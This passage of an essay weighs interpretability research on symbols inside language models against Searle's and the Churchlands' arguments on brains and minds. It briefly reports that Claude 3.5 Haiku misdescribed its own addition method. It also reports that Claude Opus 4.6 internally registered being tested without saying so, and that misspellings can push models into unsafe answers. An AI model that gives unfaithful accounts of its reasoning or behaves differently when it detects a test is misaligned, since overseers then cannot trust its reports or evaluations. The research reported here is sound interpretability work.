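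Nanda and colleagues discovered that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. A 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. A similar formula gives a sine of 0.87, so the sum is at 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer, 2, scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

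With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1. The network separates them by using several clocks whose hands turn at different speeds. Suppose the hand of a second clock moves 150 degrees for each hour. On that clock, 3 is 150 degrees away from 2 and scores −0.87, which cancels its 0.87 on the first clock and brings its total to 0, while 2 has a total of 2. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the activity belonging to these clocks, the network failed, but deleting the rest did little harm.

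Smolensky expected that an exact description of a network would generally be possible only at the level of its units. This network is an exception, because a short equation about numbers and angles describes what it does. But the equation does not describe the atomic symbols of classical AI. If someone swapped the patterns for 3 and 7, both would be in the wrong place on the clock and the sums would come out wrong. The network was also tiny and learned only one task.

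### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn arithmetic from text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing. They then worked out which features affected which others.

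To add 36 and 59, a child would add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku uses two paths at once. On one path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums of about 92. On the other, features for numbers that end in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model outputs 95. This method works whenever the rough estimate is off by less than 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the 1.

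Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about several models, including Llama3-8B. They found that a fairly small number of neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance. Each neuron responded to a simple numerical pattern and made answers that fit the pattern more likely. One might respond when the first number lies within a certain range, and another when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Together the neurons usually favour the right answer, though none of them works it out alone. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

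Each heuristic can be written as a rule, such as "if the numbers end in 6 and 9, favour answers that end in 5", and that particular rule never fails. But the models seem to lack a single procedure, such as carrying, that works for numbers of any length. A set of heuristics works only for the ranges it covers. Models may use something closer to a procedure in longer calculations. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models internally represent discrete states when they solve problems with several digits.

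### Variables in Llama

Pinker and Prince thought the 1986 past tense model failed on verbs like "jump" because it could not represent "any stem". A rule that applies to any stem needs a variable, something that can stand for whatever item comes up. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, whose weights are public.

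They gave the model sequences that followed one of two patterns, ABA or ABB. After "lamp river lamp", "coin moss coin" and "tiger spoon", the model should continue with "tiger". If the examples were "lamp river river" and "coin moss moss", it should continue with "spoon". The words were random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. It gave the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Psychologists had earlier given seven-month-old babies the same kind of task and taken the results as evidence that people process symbols.

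Each layer of a transformer carries out attention several times in parallel, with different learned weights, and each of these operations is called an attention head. Yang and colleagues found heads of three types, which do their work one after another:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, compare the third word of an example with the words before it. They record whether it matches the first word or the second, and largely leave out what the word is.
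- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, use these records to predict whether an A or a B should come next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example, here "tiger", and make it the answer.

To test the first of these steps, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts such as "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". The third word is the same in both, but it is an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer required by the other pattern, which would not have happened if the heads had recorded only the word. When Yang and colleagues deleted the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to delete almost all of the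 heads to do as much damage.

Yang and colleagues say the model only approximates symbol processing. The heads' activity depended mainly on whether a word was an A or a B, but it still carried some information about the word itself. They suggest this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others when the logic is the same.

Yang and colleagues compare what the heads record to variables in an ordinary computer, which are implemented in a similar way, by storing the location of a value and looking it up when needed. "Variable" therefore seems a reasonable name even if the heads track only positions, which is possible because in this task A is always the first word of an example and B is always the second. A stronger reason for caution is that the experiment covers two very simple patterns, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were concerned with thought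 in general.

### When a network learns the rule

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) followed up this work by training their own networks from scratch on the same two patterns. They wanted to know whether variables come from the transformer's design or from the examples it learns from.

They used a measure called the flip rate, which is how often the network switches to the answer the other pattern requires when they change its activity but not the words. For each layer, they averaged the network's activity at the third word of many ABA examples, did the same for ABB examples, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the activity in a new case. A network that represents the pattern separately from the words should nearly always switch.

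| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied training | More varied training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words or more: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |
| Share of words that always play the same role | All of them: near 0% | None of them: 98% |

The last row is the most informative. Suppose "lamp" only ever appears as an A during training and "river" only as a B. A network can then learn which words are As without learning the patterns. Like the others, networks trained this way got nearly everything right on new examples of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, so that "lamp" was a B, the networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but networks with much larger vocabularies still succeeded. Two networks can therefore get the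 same score on an ordinary test even though only one has learned the rule.

The network's design mattered much less than its training examples. Li and Webb removed several features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90 per cent or higher. They also tried a plain layered network with no attention, which had a flip rate of 100 per cent in all five runs, though it took about twice as many training steps to reach its best accuracy. This network had 17 million weights, about a thousand times as many as NETtalk, but its design was much closer to that of 1980s networks than to that of a language model. Its success counts against the view that such networks could never learn a rule that applies to arbitrary items. The results also fit poorly with the Churchlands' emphasis on architecture, at least for this skill.

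These experiments confirm only part of what Yang and colleagues found. The small transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, they applied the rule by rotating the patterns for the last two words so that the right one ended up where the output layer would read it. Li and Webb suspect that more varied rules would produce the missing heads, but they have not tested this. They also do not know how the network without attention carries out the rule.

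Some of the networks with small vocabularies changed their method during training. They first solved the task with simple statistics about the words, and their flip rate rose sharply only when training continued long after they had become accurate. So whether a given network uses a rule can depend on how long it has been trained.

### Roles and fillers

Smolensky is among the researchers who now argue that ordinary networks contain symbolic structure. In 1990 he proposed tensor products for designing networks that could represent who did what to whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, examines whether networks come to use something like tensor products without being designed to.

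McCoy and colleagues start with a network that has learned to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Half of the network encodes the list as a single vector, and the other half turns the vector into the answer. They train a separate model to imitate these vectors using only a formula, which combines letters with their positions by Smolensky's method and then applies one fixed transformation. They feed the formula's vectors into the second half of the original network. If the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured what the second half needs.

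The formula cannot imitate just any code. If it numbers positions from the left, for example, its vectors must satisfy this equation:

V M Z = Q M Z − Q S + V S

Subtracting Q S and adding V S replaces a Q in first place with a V, and the S in second place cancels out. Such equations would not hold for a network that stored each list as an arbitrary pattern.

With positions counted from both ends of the list, the formula worked almost perfectly. In ten copies of the reversing network, the lowest share of correct answers was 99.98 per cent. Across four kinds of network and three tasks, the lowest average was 97.3 per cent. A formula that identified each letter's position by its two neighbours did worse, even though it had 729 roles instead of 21. Rumelhart and McClelland had used this kind of coding for sounds in their past tense model. A formula that ignored order also failed, except when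 the task was to put letters in alphabetical order, where their original order does not matter.

McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They took the vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", this network reconstructed the sentence correctly every time, even when they replaced the model's vector with one from a formula whose roles were subject, verb and object. For more complicated sentences, a formula based on word order worked better than one based on grammar, so these vectors do not seem to contain the sentence diagrams that linguists draw.

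This experiment does not show that the language models themselves use the structure, because a separate network was reading the vectors. McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-OSS's internal vectors with values computed from formulas while the model worked on arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, and they report that suitable formulas approximated the vectors well. They could also edit what the vectors represented. For example, when the model read "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they could move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

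This result answers part of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to tensor products, that the symbols are not really present in the vector and so cannot cause anything. No single number in the vector stands for "clever", but a particular change to the whole vector moves "clever" and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, and the model responds to that change. McCoy and colleagues also found that a formula fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject still worked for sentences in which it was. The models evidently combine words with roles in a regular way, as Fodor and Pylyshyn said a systematic mind must.

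The method requires researchers to guess the roles in advance, and a formula that works may contain distinctions that the network does not make. The formula also describes only the vectors, not how the network produces them. McCoy and colleagues compare this to describing a feather without explaining how it grows.

For complicated sentences, the network trained to reconstruct them often did better with the formula's vectors than with the language model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that language models have symbolic structure but implement it imperfectly, and that the formula removes the noise. But some of what they call noise could be information that the model uses for other purposes, such as predicting the next word, and that makes sentences harder to reconstruct for a network trained only to repeat them.

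### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma again

Yang and colleagues think their findings partly support Fodor and Pylyshyn, who held that a network could explain systematic thought only by implementing a classical system. The model performed an abstract task by developing its own form of symbol processing, so the findings also count against researchers who thought networks would need built-in machinery for symbols.

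Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) draw a different lesson in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Their co-authors include Webb and McCoy, who worked on the studies described above. They argue that people's ability to combine ideas and produce new ones was a main reason for believing that minds use symbols, but that it is no longer good evidence because networks now do much the same. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training text shared. The researchers propose that symbols describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, while networks better explain how both solve them.

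Griffiths and colleagues recognise that this argument works only if networks do not solve the problems by using symbols internally. They think networks probably fall somewhere between implementing a traditional symbolic system and doing without symbols altogether, and that philosophers and researchers still need to decide when one system counts as implementing another.

If networks only approximate symbolic systems, psychologists cannot ignore the network underneath, as Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they could. Describing Llama in terms of the variables A and B would not explain why the particular words sometimes affect its answers. To explain those mistakes, researchers have to examine the patterns that carry the variables, because these also contain traces of the words. Griffiths and colleagues mention similar lapses, such as when a misspelling or a change of tone leads a model to respond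 unsafely to a dangerous request.

### What counts as subsymbolic now

If researchers can redescribe a network as manipulating symbols, Chalmers says that "we should move to that higher level", and the network is then no longer protected from Searle's argument. The more symbols researchers find inside language models, the weaker this defence of networks becomes.

The findings suggest that Chalmers's criterion has to apply to one skill at a time rather than to a model as a whole. Llama3-70B comes close to manipulating symbols when it completes ABA patterns, while a smaller model from the same family adds numbers with a bag of heuristics.

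The formulas of McCoy and colleagues also separate symbolic structure from atomic symbols, which Chalmers treated together. He objected to classical symbols because an atom such as ELEPHANT has no internal structure that matters. In the formulas, a sentence has parts and roles much like a classical expression, but each part is a pattern of numbers, and similar words can have similar patterns. A network could therefore arrange its concepts symbolically without having atomic symbols for them. It would be symbolic by Chalmers's criterion if the description in terms of words and roles were exact, but his reason for doubting that classical symbols have meaning would not apply.

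His criterion also faces a challenge from the opposite direction. His defence of networks works best if single units do not stand for anything, and for years many interpretability researchers thought they usually did not. The standard explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the company Goodfire, that this was mostly a misreading. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of one well-known image network. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the layer's neurons became easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training images. He believes that most neurons in very large language models are also understandable.

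testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post, reports a related result from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in a language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The post adds that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the same methods work on their unpublished models. If Cammarata is right, many neurons are both tokens and representations, and by Chalmers's standard such networks look more symbolic than he expected. But a neuron that responds to a recognisable thing may still stand for only part of a concept, as NETtalk's output units stood for features of sounds.

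### How complete the descriptions are

No one has a complete description of a large language model at the level of symbols, or at any other level that people can follow. The best accounts cover particular tasks, often in small networks or with short, artificial inputs. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain whole networks by breaking them into understandable parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

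One newer method translates a model's activity into ordinary sentences instead of listing its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a vector of this activity in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped reveal cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. The training directly rewards accurate rebuilding, but not faithful explanations. The descriptions are useful, but they are informal and incomplete, as Smolensky expected of any conceptual description of a network.

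This does not yet confirm his hypothesis that exact descriptions at that level generally do not exist. Researchers have only failed to find one for a large language model so far. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the team's change of course, including the need to investigate recent incidents of unwanted behaviour. Others still think the original goal is within reach. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to steady progress in finding simpler circuits that match a network's behaviour more faithfully. Researchers could also easily have missed Nanda's clock, because the trigonometry is not apparent in the network's weights unless someone checks for it.

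## How much like a brain a machine would have to be

Variables in Llama and clocks in a small transformer would not change Searle's mind. He thinks minds come from what brains physically do, which a description of a network's structure leaves out. He bases this part of his case on a fourth axiom, "Brains cause minds", and draws three more conclusions:

- Conclusion 2: Any other system that can cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains.
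- Conclusion 3: Any artefact that produces mental phenomena must duplicate the specific causal powers of brains, and it cannot do that just by running a formal program.
- Conclusion 4: Human brains do not produce mental phenomena solely by running a program.

### What follows from axiom 4

The Churchlands do not dispute axiom 4. Defenders of strong AI can accept it too, and add that brains cause minds by running the right program. Searle denies this in conclusion 4, but that conclusion follows from conclusion 1, not from axiom 4. If a brain produced its mind solely by running a program, that program would be enough for a mind, and Searle has already concluded that no program is. The second half of conclusion 3 depends on conclusion 1 in the same way, so anyone who rejects axiom 3 has no reason to accept either claim.

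Searle says that conclusion 2 follows "trivially", and it does if "equivalent" only means equally able to cause minds. His comparison with an electric engine, which does not need petrol, fits this reading. But an engineer can measure an engine's power in kilowatts before putting it in a car. Nobody knows what to measure in a brain, so all engineers can learn from conclusion 2 is that a machine with a mind must be able to cause a mind.

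Conclusion 3 sounds stronger because it mentions the *specific* powers of brains, but the engine comparison does not support the word "specific". A petrol engine's specific powers include producing exhaust fumes, which an electric engine does not need to do.

Searle cites thirst as evidence that the details of the brain matter. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, cause at least some kinds of thirst, and a peptide called angiotensin II makes those neurons fire. Searle infers from cases like this that brains cause mental states through their biochemistry. A simulation of the same firing would reproduce its pattern without the chemistry.

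Angiotensin II comes early in this chain of causes, and something else can take its place. In 2015, Yuki Oka, Mingyu Ye and Charles Zuker altered neurons in a part of the mouse brain that detects the hormone, so that light would make them fire. When they switched on the light, mice that had already drunk their fill started drinking again. This suggests that the brain does not need the hormone for thirst once the right neurons are firing. But the experiment measured drinking, not the feeling of thirst, and it does not show whether anything could replace the neurons.

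### The pizza that stays whole

Searle's warning against confusing simulation with duplication also relies on comparisons. A program can model every chemical step by which a stomach digests pizza without digesting any pizza. Nobody expects to get wet in a pool of ping-pong balls that represent water molecules. Searle thinks it equally obvious that a simulated brain will not produce what a real brain produces, even if the simulation is accurate "down to the last synapse".

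Digestion is a change in food, so whatever digests a pizza has to act on the pizza. But a program that simulates a person multiplying 12 by 12 arrives at 144, a real answer that someone could use to order floor tiles. Searle insists that his distinction applies to thinking about arithmetic as much as to feeling angst, and he can say that the program produces 144 without thinking about numbers. He may be right, but the comparison with digestion does not show it. We would first need to know whether thinking is more like digesting food or more like getting an answer, which is close to Chalmers's question about whether a mind is more like heat or like a causal loop.

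Searle says people make an exception for minds because they have inherited a little behaviourism and a little dualism. Their behaviourism is the assumption that anything that behaves as if it thinks must think. Dualism is the belief that the mind is separate from the body, and Searle argues that only someone who believed this could hope to create a mind just by designing a program.

Searle's accusation of dualism is unfair to most defenders of strong AI. They agree that a mind needs a physical system, just as a tune needs an instrument or a voice, but deny that it needs one particular kind. Searle's real complaint is that they treat the mind as more like a tune than like digestion, and calling this dualism does not show that they are wrong.

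### Which powers matter

The Churchlands reply that an artificial mind does not need all of a brain's causal powers. Brains can smell bad when they rot, harbour the slow virus then thought to cause kuru, and turn yellow when stained with horseradish peroxidase. The Churchlands compare requiring all this of a machine to requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. They conclude that Searle must mean only the powers relevant to conscious intelligence, and say that research has to find out which those are.

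They illustrate the possibilities with a drawing of the nervous system at seven scales, from single molecules through synapses, neurons and circuits to the whole system, which is about a metre long. An artificial brain might have to match the real one at every scale or only at some. In their other article of 1990, Churchland and Sejnowski admit that until there is a mature theory, researchers have only "hunches" about which biological details a model needs.

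The Churchlands also say that Searle hints at a much stronger requirement, that a machine must reproduce the brain at every level, including the biochemical. Searle emphasises biochemistry but does not go that far, since he allows that silicon might work.

### A retina made of silicon

The Churchlands' example of a brain part without biochemicals comes from Carver Mead's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology, which built an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea, the part of the inner ear that sorts sounds by pitch. *A Silicon Model of Early Visual Processing* (Mead and Mahowald, 1988) describes the retina, a chip with 48 rows of 48 light sensors in a quarter of a square centimetre.

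Each sensor produces a voltage proportional to the logarithm of the brightness. Resistors connect it to its six neighbours, and this network averages the voltages over a small area, with nearby sensors counting most. An amplifier outputs the difference between each sensor's voltage and this local average. The table shows an example for a row of sensors that crosses from a dark area into a light one. For simplicity, the average in the table covers only a sensor and its two neighbours.

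| Sensor | Brightness | Logarithm | Local average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 100 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The output marks the edge but not the even areas on either side. If the room becomes ten times brighter, every logarithm and every average rises by 1, so the outputs stay the same. This helps an eye work in both moonlight and daylight. Marking edges this way also produces a known illusion, in which people see an extra-dark strip and an extra-light strip where two shades meet.

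In a real retina, light-sensitive cells, horizontal cells and bipolar cells do these three jobs. Mead and Mahowald compared the chip's output with recordings from a mudpuppy salamander's bipolar cells and from cells in a cat's retina. The curves had similar shapes, but the chip's response to a flash took tens of milliseconds to settle, while the mudpuppy's took about a second.

In animals, the distance over which horizontal cells average the light can change, probably under the control of the chemical dopamine. In the chip, a voltage controls a similar adjustment. This is especially relevant to Searle because, at least for this purpose, dopamine matters only for its effect on the averaging.

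The chips therefore support the Churchlands' modest claim that these early stages of seeing and hearing do not need biochemicals, but they do not show much more than that. The retina chip leaves out the later retinal layers and the nerve pulses that carry their results to the brain, and Mead and Mahowald call their first systems "simple and stupid". The Churchlands accept that the chip does not see anything, since its output does not go to an artificial thalamus or cortex. In her 1992 thesis, *VLSI Analogs of Neuronal Visual Processing*, Mahowald connected silicon retinas to a chip that estimates the distance to objects, but this was still a very small part of a visual system.

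The Churchlands also say that the chips are not "mere simulations" of the kind Searle mocks, because they respond to real light and sound as it arrives. Maher, DeWeerth and colleagues (1989) similarly say in *Implementing Neural Architectures Using Analog VLSI Circuits* that their technology can emulate biological systems as well as simulate them. However, a fast digital processor with a camera could compute the same logarithms and differences and respond to real light in real time. If that processor does not also duplicate the retina's work, then what matters about Mead's chips must be their continuous voltages, and the Churchlands do not explain why those would matter to a mind.

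### A transformer compared with the Churchlands' list

The Churchlands list three ways brains differ from conventional computers. Brains process signals in millions of pathways at once. The rate at which a neuron fires varies continuously with its input. When one group of neurons sends connections to another, the second often sends connections back.

The optic nerve delivers almost a million signals in parallel, whereas desktop computers in 1990 handled 8, 16 or 32 bits at a time. A current AI chip performs thousands of multiplications at once, and a transformer can process all the words of a question together within each layer. But the chip still has to fetch the model's weights from memory before using them. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights takes up 140 billion bytes. Memory that supplies 4 trillion bytes a second takes 35 milliseconds to deliver them, and the chip must fetch them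 again for the next token. In a brain, each connection's strength is stored at the connection itself, and all the connections can work at once.

The activities in a transformer are graded in the same sense as NETtalk's, since they are numbers with many possible values. The chip represents them digitally, with 65,536 possible patterns for a 16-bit number and 256 for an 8-bit one, but this difference does not seem important. A neuron that fires at most 100 times a second can send only about five pulses in 50 milliseconds, so a receiving neuron that only counted them could distinguish about six levels. Neurons may also use the exact timing of pulses, which would let them transmit more information.

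*Returning connections.* A transformer is least like a brain in this respect. When a standard language model reads "The bank was steep and muddy", it computes a vector for "bank" before taking account of "muddy", and it never revises that vector. It can still work out that the bank belongs to a river, because later vectors can draw on earlier ones. But higher layers cannot send anything back to lower layers, except by choosing a token that the model then reads as new input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that choice carries at most 17 bits of information. According to the Churchlands, returning connections give the brain a continuing activity of its own, partly independent of what reaches the senses. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, allow that a transformer producing text can be interpreted as a recurrent system, in which each state affects the next.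 This recurrence is much narrower than the brain's, and it stops when the answer is finished.

The result of the comparison also depends on whether we look at the simulated network or the processor that runs it. The Churchlands were inconsistent about this, since they used networks simulated on ordinary computers as evidence for what brain-like machines could do, but praised Mead's chips for not being simulations. Transformers have two of the three features if we judge the simulated network, but at most a rough version of one or two if we judge the physical machine.

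### How simple a neuron is

In their list, the Churchlands also call the neuron "comparatively simple", a description that has held up less well. In 2021, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how large an artificial network has to be to imitate a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They started with a detailed computer model of a large rat neuron, including its dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and trained artificial networks to predict when the model neuron would fire, to the nearest millisecond.

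*Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reports that accurately imitating one neuron took a network with five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from the Hebrew University's brain centre (ELSC), puts the network's size at 600 to 900 simple artificial units. Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules in the dendrites that make the effect of one signal depend on others arriving nearby. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with one hidden layer was enough to imitate it.

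Human neurons may be even more complex. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025) describes a dendrite that becomes active when either of two groups of inputs is active, but not when both are. A single weighted-sum unit cannot do this, which is why the small network described earlier needed the hidden units Any and Both.

If all 86 billion neurons in a brain needed 600 to 900 units each, a Chinese gym with one person per unit would need the populations of 6,000 to 9,500 Earths. That is nearly as many as the Churchlands calculated from different assumptions. But most of the brain's neurons are much smaller than the one Beniaguev studied.

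The number of layers also depends partly on the type of network. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial neuron with about 20 internal memories that fade at different speeds. It needed about 53,000 adjustable numbers to match the same rat neuron, and a version whose inputs were grouped into branches needed only about 8,000. The earlier network had needed around 10 million. So a real neuron does far more than add up its inputs, but a fairly small program with the right structure can copy much of what it does.

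This makes the units of a transformer poor models of neurons, but it does not help Searle much, because a network can make up for simple units by having more of them. Both studies imitated a computer model rather than a living cell, so they would have missed anything the model left out.

### Whether brains could learn by backpropagation

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, called most neural networks of the 1980s "unrealistic in important respects" in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (Crick, 1989). He objected especially to backpropagation, because a neuron sends its output along a fibre called an axon, and an error signal cannot return along the same axon. Churchland and Sejnowski conceded this, but suggested that the brain's returning connections might carry the errors instead.

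In the earlier worked example of backpropagation, the calculation of hidden unit 1's error signal used the weight of its connection to the output unit, 1.00. A separate returning connection would also need that weight, and the two weights would have to stay equal as they changed. *Local processors*, a review from October 2026, still gives this need for symmetric pathways as a reason to consider backpropagation biologically implausible.

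One answer is that the weights need not match exactly. If the returning connection had a weight of 0.5, hidden unit 1's error signal would be 0.012 instead of 0.023, about half the size but in the right direction. A weight of −0.5 would make the signal point in the wrong direction. In feedback alignment, the returning weights are random and fixed, but the forward weights gradually adjust until the error signals become useful. This method works well on small tasks but has done much worse than backpropagation on hard ones.

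Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed solution in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. Their simulated cortex has one set of neurons for representing things and another for errors, with connections between areas based on those in a monkey's visual cortex. Each connection changes according to local signals, and the network learns continuously, without separate phases for answering and correcting. It approximates backpropagation and performs about as well as ordinary networks on a range of tests. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) describes a rival model that computes errors inside the dendrites by comparing signals from higher areas with inhibition from nearby cells.

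These models show that something like backpropagation could work in a brain, but not that any brain uses it. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, looked for evidence in six mice. In each mouse, they chose two groups of four or five neurons to control the angle of stripes on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, activity in the other turned them away, and the mouse got a reward when the stripes reached the target.

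This design let the researchers know which neurons should become more active and which less, something nobody knows when an animal learns an ordinary skill. When the stripes moved towards the target, signals in the dendrites were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. The pattern reversed when the stripes moved away. If the brain broadcast one general signal of success or failure, it should have reached both groups alike. When Francioni and colleagues suppressed the dendrites' activity, the mice failed to learn properly. Announcing the paper's publication in *Nature* in February 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quoted Mark Harnett, the study's senior researcher, as calling it the first biological evidence of such neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex.

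The signals differed from those of standard backpropagation because they followed changes in the error, not its size. They were also weak: predictions based on them of whether a mouse was about to succeed were right 57 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Francioni and colleagues do not yet know where the signals come from, or whether they change connections directly. The whole brain is also unlikely to follow a single learning rule, since even one neuron can follow different rules in different dendrites, according to PsyPost's *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*.

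Crick's objection is therefore weaker than it was, but it still applies. It is also a better objection to networks as models of learning than to the idea that they could think. Two networks with the same design and weights will respond identically, even if one learned by backpropagation and the other by a rule from a mouse's brain. One lasting difference is that people keep learning as they talk, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

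Learning is also an obstacle for neuromorphic chips, which continue Mead's attempt to build hardware organized like the brain. Their artificial neurons usually send signals only after reaching a threshold, and their memory is kept nearby. In 2025, Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights for one such chip, Intel's Loihi 2. In preliminary tests, it produced text up to three times as fast as transformers on a small conventional chip, using half the energy. But the model was tiny by current standards, and it had learned its weights on ordinary hardware. *Local processors* explains that sending errors across a whole neuromorphic system is difficult, and Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest networks of every kind still depend on backpropagation or closely related methods.

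### Predicting brain activity from networks

Researchers also test for likeness by checking whether activity in a network can predict activity in a brain. They record people's brain activity as they read sentences, give the same sentences to a language model, and fit a formula that predicts the recordings from the model's activity. They then test the formula on sentences they did not use to fit it.

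In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. For two of the sets, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that any model could be expected to predict, given the noise in the measurements. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* (2025) reports that networks trained only to recognise speech predicted how many pulses neurons at single sites in the brains of squirrel monkeys would fire within 20 milliseconds. At some sites, the networks explained essentially all the variation that could be explained.

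In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined the recordings used in the 2021 study and found that the timing of the scans explained much of the language models' success. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart resemble each other. If researchers choose their test scans at random, many will fall between two scans used to fit the formula, and a formula can predict those without any information about language. A measure based only on closeness in time did better than the language models.

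Feghhi and colleagues then used separate blocks of text for testing, and concentrated on recordings of people reading short passages. They found that untrained models, with random weights, predicted nothing about brain activity beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could explain. Some researchers had taken the surprisingly good predictions of such models as a sign that the transformer's design is brain-like. For trained models, sentence length, position and the ordinary meanings of the words accounted for most of the predictive score. Only a small remainder depended on how context changes a word's meaning, which attention is designed to capture.

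Models can also become more capable without becoming more brain-like. In *From Language to Cognition* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models through their training. The models' match with the brain's language areas improved early, as they learned grammar, and then levelled off while their reasoning and knowledge of the world kept improving.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the network does the same thing as the brain. Churchland and Sejnowski gave an example in 1990. Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski had trained a network to work out a surface's curvature from the shading in a picture. Its hidden units came to respond best to bars and edges at particular angles, much like certain cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Neuroscientists generally assumed that those cells detect the outlines of objects. The network's units, however, were measuring curvature inside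 the outlines. To find out what a unit does, researchers also have to look at where its signals go and what effect they have there.

### Whether a mind needs a living body

The similarities discussed so far all concern how information is processed. Anil Seth and Ned Block, who both published defences of a biological view in 2025, think these may be the wrong ones.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that brains lack the clean division between hardware and software that lets a program move from one computer to another. What a neuron does depends on its chemistry, energy supply and past activity. Brains also work in continuous time, whereas a program gives the same result even if a minute passes between steps. Above all, brains are alive, and their cells constantly rebuild themselves. Seth thinks conscious experience grows out of the brain's work of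 keeping the body within the limits it needs to survive, and a language model has no such limits.

Block, in *Can only meat machines be conscious?*, separates the role a process plays in a computation from the biological mechanism that carries it out. An obvious candidate for such a mechanism is the way neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. Block does not claim to know that any such mechanism is necessary for consciousness. He points out that advanced AI has a better claim to consciousness than a simple animal if computational roles are what matter, but a weaker claim if the mechanisms are.

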